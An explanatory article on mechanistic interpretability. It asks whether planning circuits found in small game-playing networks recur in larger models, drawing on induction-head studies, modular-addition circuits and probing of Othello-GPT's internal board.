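# Whether planning circuits found in small networks reappear in larger models

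## What counts as a planning circuit, and what it would mean for one to reappear

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses the procedure that produces those outputs, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. In several networks that play board games, solve puzzles or find routes, they have found what looks like planning. The network's internal numbers contain information about moves several steps ahead, and the next move depends on that information. Most of these networks are small compared with current language models. Researchers don't yet know whether the same machinery appears in other networks, including larger ones. The answer matters because small networks are far easier to analyse.

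### Inside a network

A neural network takes its input, such as a chess position, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights (the settings that training adjusts, also called parameters), applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. When researchers write that a network "represents" something, they mean that some pattern in the activations varies with it.

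Many of the networks studied for planning are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in its input: each word fragment (token) of a text, or each square of a board. That running list is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel between components. Each layer adds to it:

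$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention part has added its output. The attention part consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each of the positions available to it, then adds a transformed mix of their contents. Heads therefore move information between positions, such as the squares of a chessboard. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Because the stream is a sum of these additions, a researcher can ask how much any one head contributed to the output. Convolutional networks, the other architecture common in this work, typically combine only neighbouring squares at each layer, so information crosses the board gradually.

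A single-pass network runs each layer once per output, while a recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly, with the activations from one round entering the next. The difference matters because planning takes multiple steps. If a procedure extends a line of play by one move per layer, a twelve-layer single-pass network can extend it by at most twelve moves, and training has to build the procedure separately in each layer. A recurrent network with three layers, run three times per move, performs nine layer computations with only three layers' worth of weights, and it can perform more if run for longer. Language models fall between the two, because each token takes a single pass but then joins the input for the next one.

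### Planning, look-ahead, search and heuristics

In an example chess position, White has a king on h1, a rook on a7 and a knight on e4. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on f8 and a queen on c5. It is White's move.

White can force mate by moving the knight to f6 with check. Black's only legal reply is to move the king to h8, and the rook then mates on h7. The knight could instead take the queen, but Black's bishop would recapture, leaving White with a rook against a bishop, which is decent but worse than mate.

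A heuristic is a rule that scores moves from features of the current position, without representing what follows. For example, the heuristic "take the most valuable piece available" favors knight takes queen. Look-ahead means representing specific future moves and using them to choose the current one. A network with look-ahead would represent the rook's later move to h7 in its activations while computing the knight's move, and it would score the knight check highly because of that later move. Search is look-ahead that also compares alternatives. The activations would represent the capture and recapture as well as the check and mate, with a value for each line, and the network would choose the move that begins the line with the better value.

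Planning, the broadest of these terms, means representing possible future actions or outcomes and using that representation to choose the present action. Look-ahead and search are both forms of planning, but a network could also plan by representing only an outcome, without any later move. For example, its activations could mark h8 as the square where the black king will be trapped, and that mark could raise the score of the knight check. In language models, the future action is a word the model has not yet written, and one definition requires both that the model represent this word in advance and that the word shape the text leading up to it.

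The move alone does not show which of these took place, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computation. Look-ahead and search both lead to the knight check here, and so would a different heuristic, such as "with a rook on the seventh row, check the king with the knight". A network trained on millions of games could easily learn a rule like that, since the mating pattern is common.

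Chess engines have searched for decades using code that programmers wrote. A policy network maps a position directly to move probabilities with no search program around it, so any search it performs must happen in its layers.

The word "circuit" comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, consisting of features (meaningful directions in the activations) and the weighted connections between them. Later researchers use the term for any set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. A planning circuit is a circuit whose computation is planning. To identify one, researchers must show that the network contains information about the future and that its choice depends on that information, and they must trace which components produce and use it.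 A world model, an internal representation of the state of the environment such as the pieces on a board, does not qualify by itself. A network needs something like this to plan, but a heuristic could use it just as well.

### What the methods can show

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not use it.

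Suppose a network scores the move "advance" by the formula $2a + b + 0c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are activations and $c$ is +1 when the opponent threatens a capture and −1 otherwise. A researcher trains a probe on 1,000 positions, half of them with a threat. The probe learns the rule "$c$ above zero means threat" and gets all 1,000 right. As a standard check, the researcher then assigns the labels at random, and the probe gets only about half of the new cases right. Its earlier success therefore came from the activations and not from its own flexibility, which makes this a perfect result by the usual standards of probing.

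In one threatened position, $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, which gives a score of 2. Replacing $a$ with −0.5, copied from another position, lowers the score to 0. Replacing $c$ with −1, its value in a position without the threat, leaves the score at 2, so the threat is encoded in the activations but doesn't affect the move.

Replacing values in this way is activation patching. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

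$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $M$ is some measure of its output (the score of "advance", say) and $\tilde{h}_S$ is the substituted activation, usually from a run on an altered input. A variant called path patching replaces only what travels along one connection, which lets researchers trace a route through the network.

A large effect is good evidence that the output depends on the patched activation. A zero effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the invented formula is instead $2a + b - \max(c, d)$, where $c$ and $d$ both equal +1 under threat and −1 otherwise, and the threatened position scores 1. Patching $c$ alone to −1 leaves the maximum at 1, so the score does not change. Patching both raises it to 3. A researcher who patched one place at a time would miss that this network uses the threat. Barez and colleagues give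 the same warning about experiments that erase information, because redundant copies or alternative routes can preserve the behaviour.

Ablation is a cruder test than patching. The researcher sets a component or connection to zero, or to its average value, and sees what fails. If the behaviour degrades, the component was necessary for it, though some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input, since the component may never be zero in normal operation. The converse test keeps the circuit and replaces everything outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. Small circuits rarely pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, so "the circuit for X" usually means the main part of the mechanism.

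In steering, the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the activations instead of removing something from them, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector may be the direction that a probe found, or the difference between average activations in two kinds of situation. If adding the "rook to h7" direction made a chess network prefer moves that prepare rook to h7, that would be much better evidence of look-ahead than the probe alone. It would still not explain how the network computes the direction in ordinary play, and a large $\alpha$ can change behaviour through mechanisms the network does not normally use. A direction that works for one model or task may also fail on another.

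The logit lens needs no training. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, $W_U h_\ell$, to get the prediction the model would make if the computation stopped there. In a twelve-layer model, the eventual answer might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place by the end. This makes the method useful for seeing when an answer forms. But earlier layers may store information in a format that doesn't fit the final matrix, so the lens can miss an answer that is already present. Like a probe, it also doesn't show whether later layers use the information it finds.

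### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues made three claims in their essay, all labelled speculative. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence came from vision. Units that respond to curves appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image-recognition networks of different design. Low-level features of this kind also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. They called this evidence anecdotal. For a proper test, they said, researchers should characterise several features in detail, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. This standard is demanding, and it is useful for judging planning studies.

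"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a range of possible outcomes. If universality holds strongly, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for any model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". In between, some lessons would transfer between models and others would not.

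Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, turned that range into two hypotheses. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles, but each implements them in features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. A researcher who has understood one network would therefore understand similarly trained networks under the strong form, but under the weak form would have only a good guess about what to look for in them.

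Researchers define weak and strong universality differently. Barez and colleagues define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms that models implement, and strong universality as convergence in their internal representations. Suppose two chess networks store the board in the same way but choose moves by different procedures. This is evidence for strong universality as Barez and colleagues define it, but evidence against it as Chughtai and colleagues define it, because the circuits differ. The ambiguity is serious for planning, since representations are by far the easiest thing to find. It is safer to ask separately whether representations, algorithms and circuits recur.

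### Representation, algorithm, implementation

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining any information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how a physical system, or here a set of weights and units, realises those representations and procedures.

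When comparing planning circuits, the computational level is mostly given because two chess networks, for example, face the same problem. Marr's middle level combines two things, and networks can share one without the other. Separating them gives three distinct claims that someone might make on finding "the same" circuit in another network.

- **Representation:** the other network stores the same information. In the chess example, a probe can find the coming rook move to h7 in both.
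- **Algorithm:** the other network runs the same procedure. Both start from the knight check and work forward to the mate, say, whereas a third network might start from the mating square and work back.
- **Implementation:** the other network builds the procedure from matching parts. In both, an attention head in the middle layers carries information from h7 back to f6. A convolutional network has no attention heads, so it could share the algorithm but would have to build it some other way.

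Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. If two probes both find the rook move, that establishes the first claim but neither of the other two.

The algorithmic claim is also difficult because an algorithm can be described more or less abstractly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the example of breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may write it with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled code can look very different, yet both programs perform breadth-first search. They argue that circuits earlier researchers had taken for different algorithms are, in the same sense, versions of a single one. But if the description is loose enough, nearly any two networks that solve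 a problem share an algorithm. "Looks at future moves and picks a good one" would cover most conceivable chess planners, so finding it in two networks would mean little.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to measure whether two networks use the same algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit of interest, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then test whether similarity between activations is enough to tell one network's variants from the other network. A score near 1 means it is not, and the two networks count as equivalent. To calibrate the measure, they hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using four procedures that sort the list and two that count. The measure treats sameness of algorithm as a matter of degree.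 Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting against counting scored 0.01.

They then tested real language models on a small grammatical task. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should supply "Mary". The models came from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, so family mattered far more than size. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would be enough to understand the one with 2.8 billion. They also cite an earlier finding that circuits in larger models need more components even when the algorithm stays the same, so an algorithm can recur without its implementation matching exactly. Other researchers had already mapped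 the circuits by hand, and the method relied on those maps to make its variants, so it only confirmed a known grouping. The task also doesn't involve planning. Still, the result is a concrete case of a mechanism that reappears in a model more than ten times larger but not in a different model family.

### What "larger" can mean

Researchers usually measure a network's scale by its number of parameters, but this can be misleading for planning because it doesn't show how many layers run in sequence. A standard transformer has roughly $12 L d^2$ parameters, leaving aside the input and output tables, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width of the residual stream. A network with six layers of width 512 has about 19 million. Doubling the width or using 24 layers instead of six would each raise the total to about 75 million. But a circuit that extends a plan by one move per layer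 could add at most 24 moves in the deeper network and six in the wider one, the same as in the original.

A larger model may also have a different architecture. The small network might be a recurrent convolutional network, for example, and the large one a transformer. The training signal may differ. A network that learns to win by trial and error is rewarded for foresight that helps it win, while one that learns to imitate recorded moves is rewarded for matching them, whether or not they were good moves. The larger model's task may be broader. A Sokoban agent only plays Sokoban, whereas a language model uses its weights to model everything people write about, and planning may account for only a small share of them. Data and length of training vary too.

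Most comparisons change several of these at once. Even GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both training text and details of design, so the score of 0.13 between them can't be attributed to any one difference. Comparing a Sokoban agent with a chess transformer changes the game, the architecture, the training signal and the size. Finding the same mechanism in both would be impressive because so much else differs, but if it appeared in only one, the comparison wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

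The cleanest baseline is to train the same network twice with different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. If two seeds produce different circuits, a difference between a small network and a large one may have nothing to do with size. Size can also make circuits harder to detect, because larger networks have more room for redundant routes, like $c$ and $d$ in the invented formula. A patch that breaks a behaviour in a small network may leave it intact in a large one because a second copy of the information gets through. A researcher who patched only the first copy would wrongly conclude that the circuit was gone.

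## Induction heads and modular addition: two tests of whether circuits recur

Researchers have tested recurrence most thoroughly on two kinds of circuit that involve no planning. The first is induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, which appear in language models of very different sizes. The second is circuits for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Researchers study these in tiny networks, which they can train by the hundred and analyze almost completely. Researchers at first took induction heads as evidence for universality, and some later took modular addition as evidence against it, but newer work complicates both interpretations.

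### How an induction head works

When a token A appears again in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed A earlier. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears near the start of a novel, the head raises the score of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. The weight it gives to an earlier position depends on how well that position's key matches the query. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers.

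1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 6 gives its weight to position 5. It copies information about A into the residual stream at position 6, which now contains both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A".
2. In the later layer, the induction head at position 20 computes its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the "token before" information, so position 6 is the best match.
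3. The induction head copies the content of position 6 to position 20, which raises the score of B as the next token.

The procedure works for any A and B, even in random sequences that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour, not by this wiring. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. Heads with different wiring can meet this definition, and in GPT-2 some apparently do. If A appears at positions 5 and 20, an earlier head at position 20 finds the first A and copies its position, 5, instead of its content. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to position 6. Both versions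 find the earlier A and copy the token after it, so at that level of description they use the same algorithm but implement it differently.

The induction algorithm may not require attention. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba, a language-model architecture with no attention heads, performs induction by a mechanism similar to the transformer's, with slight differences in implementation.

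### The evidence in small and large models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. The smallest had one layer and no MLPs. Their "full-scale" series ran from 13 million parameters in four layers to 13 billion in 40. They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th.

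Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gain from context rose from below 0.15 nats before this window to about 0.4 after it, and induction heads formed in the same window. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The gain stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same for models of every size.

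Induction heads and the abrupt improvement in in-context learning may appear together only because models first learn to combine heads across layers at that point, which makes several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested the link in two ways. First, they changed the architecture so that each key blends in the key of the preceding token, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Second, they removed individual heads from trained small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads.

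They had no such ablations for the full-scale models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model's training, against 200 for the small ones, so the coincidence in time is less precise. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some of the gain from context | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
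| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that the simplest explanation for large models is that they use the same mechanism as small ones, because the measurements look alike at every size. The paper also reports heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and do something more abstract as well. When the model reads a French sentence after its English version, one of these heads attends to the English word whose meaning should come next. These examples make a wider role for such heads plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's ability depends on them.

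### Function-vector heads and the role of induction at scale

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given ten countries with their capitals and then an eleventh country, a model should answer with that country's capital. Literal copying can't produce that answer, because it isn't in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry a compact encoding of a task, such as "give the capital". To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, some of the heads with the largest effects were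 induction heads, but others did not behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models (seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and Llama 2) with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. Even so, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Removing many induction heads will therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism.

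Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then doing the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above one billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy seriously, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

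The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens instead, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though this difference shrank with size. A later replication, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), found the same contrast between measures in three models. It also found that models that gain layers during training, or that run the same layers repeatedly, depended more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

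The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while they predicted artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest also did much worse but stayed above chance, possibly because it has another way to find the answer. The control removed an equal number of random heads, so the experiment did not rule out the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found.

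Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong universality. The results most strongly challenge the assumption that a circuit stays equally important as models grow. Induction scores were fairly similar across all their models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, so induction heads do recur in larger models. But the heads contribute less to learning from examples as models grow. It would therefore be largely wrong to assume that an induction head in the 7-billion-parameter model does the same job as one in a two-layer model.

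An attention head's role can also change while a single model trains. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually changed, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

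A more abstract mechanism similar to induction also recurs across model families. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Certain heads pick up "+1" from the examples and supply it at the next equals sign, much as an induction head supplies a token. The study found the same three groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though two of the heads in Mistral gave weaker signals.

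### One sum, two circuits

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their results don't show how much circuits vary between seeds. Networks that learn modular addition take little enough compute to train many times. Modular addition means computing $a + b$ and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

These networks often learn to place each number on a circle:

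$$E_a = [\cos(wa), \sin(wa)], \quad w = 2\pi k/p$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times $a$ goes round the circle as it increases from 0 to $p$. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to get from these points to the answer. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. The total is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is where 1 sits. The network has only coordinates to work with, so it uses trigonometric identities:

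$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$$

The matching formula for the sine gives 0.5, and (0.87, 0.5) is the point at 30°. This method has to multiply the two inputs. Attention makes that possible because it multiplies the content of a position by a weight that also depends on the input.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle in the direction 15°. The average of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, and the average of 5 and 8 lies directly opposite. Every pair that sums to 1 falls on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, and the network only has to find the right slice. This requires addition and absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily.

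The two methods give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, whose average lies close to the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall exactly on the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10, so the method can't tell the two sums apart. A network can avoid this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

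Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with $p = 59$. In one, they held the attention weights constant across inputs. When they isolated a single circle in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. A standard transformer with learned attention fitted the clock pattern much better.

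They then trained many networks whose attention mixed learned and fixed weights in varying proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. At some settings, widening a network is enough to change its circuit, even though the task, data and accuracy stay the same. By a strict criterion, 34% of one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those networks' algorithms unexplained.

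### What changes with the seed

Chughtai and colleagues found variation even between networks that differed only in their seed. They treated modular addition as one of a family of tasks in which a network combines two operations, such as two ways of shuffling five objects. In the procedure they describe, the network encodes each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

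$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the product. This score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to the clock.

They trained MLPs and transformers on seven such tasks, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this procedure. But a task often has several possible matrix encodings, and the networks differed in which ones they used. Shuffles of five objects have six useful encodings. Across 50 seeds, networks most often used two of them, though both the choice and the number varied. Networks usually learned the simplest encoding first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of complexity. Transformers used fewer encodings than MLPs, despite having more parameters. From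 these results, they concluded that universality holds in its weak form but not in its strong one.

Recent work helps to explain this mixture of order and chance. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained a network with 1,024 neurons on addition with $p = 15$, and every neuron settled on a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes such results to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the frequencies in a neuron compete during training and its random starting weights favour one of them. If so, the random seed determines which frequencies the network learns, but not the kind of solution. Even the kind of solution is not guaranteed, since Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a network with just one neuron need not settle on a single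 frequency.

### Two ways to reunite the circuits

By 2024, even the procedure that Chughtai and colleagues proposed was in dispute. Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits that sort the possible answers into groups instead of multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues argue that the different circuits for modular addition all share this grouping.

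The starting point is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can work out 10 + 3 modulo 12 from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. When divided by 3, the inputs leave 1 and 0, so the answer must leave 1, which limits it to 1, 4, 7 or 10. When divided by 4, the inputs leave 2 and 3, which add to 5, so the answer must leave 1, which limits it to 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

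This exact method doesn't help when $p$ is prime, as 59 is. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron's activity rises and falls in a wave as the input numbers change, so it is active for a set of answers that are neighbours on its own circle, and less active towards the edges of the set. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets. A single frequency narrows down the answer only roughly, but the right answer is the only one consistent with all of them.

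On the clock face, combining frequencies widens the margin between the correct answer and the others. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.87. With frequency 5 alone, those neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of $p$ is enough for a good margin.

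They checked this account in MLPs and in both of Zhong and colleagues' kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $p$. In the first layer, simple waves closely matched the neurons' inputs, and replacing the actual inputs with these waves usually left accuracy intact. When $p$ was 66, which has exact divisors, networks of every architecture tended to use frequencies that give exact groups. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer, so their implementation was not identical.

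Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and dispute that the clock and pizza networks have different circuits. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs trace across all possible sums. In the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and both shapes were the disc expected from a pizza circuit. The clock circuit that Zhong and colleagues describe would have produced a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

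When an MLP receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its neurons trace out a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions here. For 10 and 3, the point on the torus is (0.5, −0.87, 0, 1). Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives (0.5, 0.13), which is twice the pizza's average. The disc is therefore a flattened version of the torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either a common shape or a projection of it.

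Over 703 training runs, they also recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions for fixed and learned attention were very close, with a distance of 0.024 on a scale where identical distributions score zero. The simple MLP that adds its inputs was 0.10 to 0.12 away from them. The difference between fixed and learned attention was still statistically significant, and the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differed in how strongly their final scores depended on the gap between the inputs. These networks can therefore fairly be described as using the same algorithm, but saying they have the same circuit would overstate the match.

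This shared description yielded predictions that could have failed, about the number of frequencies and which ones a network prefers when $p$ has divisors. The geometric account also separates the MLP with side-by-side inputs from the other networks, so it does not fit them all equally well. However, both studies cover only modular addition, and McCracken and colleagues leave most other group operations untested.

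*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found a similar split between procedure and parts in language models. During training, individual heads in the circuit for the John-and-Mary sentences gained or lost roles while the algorithm stayed the same. A second network may therefore run the same planning procedure even if a search finds no matching heads or channels. To show that it does, researchers need a description of the procedure that predicts something new about the second network. They also need to intervene on that network, because induction heads in larger models kept their form but lost much of their importance for few-shot learning.

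## Board states inside transformers trained on Othello moves

Researchers have studied world models of a game board most closely in transformers trained on Othello, and have looked for them in networks of several sizes and designs.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

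*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, trained on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and the network learns to predict the next token. The input includes no picture of the board, no rules, and no information about which squares are adjacent. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second version on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time in the random-game version and 5.17% in the championship version, compared with 93.29% before training.

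Memorization can't explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

An accurate internal board could support planning, but it doesn't show that a network plans. In the random games, every legal move is equally likely regardless of its consequences, so a network can predict the next move as well as possible from the current position alone, and training doesn't reward looking ahead. Looking ahead would be more useful for predicting championship games, because experts choose moves for their consequences. Li and colleagues found that the predictions of the network trained on championship games depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. This is consistent with strategic play, but a heuristic that scores the current position could also produce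 it.

### Finding and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which score each option with a weighted sum of the activations, had error rates above 20% in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Adding a nonlinear layer to the probes cut the error rate to 1.7% for the model trained on random games and 9.4% for the model trained on championship games, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

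To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe decoded a different board. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers can otherwise recover the original position from unedited activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

For example, if Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 flips, so Black has C5, D5, E5 and D4, and White has only E4. White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6. If D5 is then changed back to white, C6 becomes illegal, because the disc it would have trapped is now White's own. But White can now use the disc on D5 as the far end of new lines, which makes B5, D3 and F5 legal. C4 and E6 stay legal. No legal game reaches this position, so the network can't have memorized the right answer.

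Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, five in this example. They counted each illegal move in the list as one error and each missing legal move as another. Over 1,000 reachable positions, editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The method worked just as well on 1,000 unreachable positions, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on its internal board.

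### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 90.9% accuracy after the first layer and 99.6% at their best, compared with about 75% using the black and white labels.

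The two codings contain the same information once it is known whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when

$$m \times p = +1$$

and white when the product is −1. In the example above, D5 is "yours" and White is to move, so the product is +1 and the disc is black. If the activations contain $m$ and $p$ separately, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them. A nonlinear probe can, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

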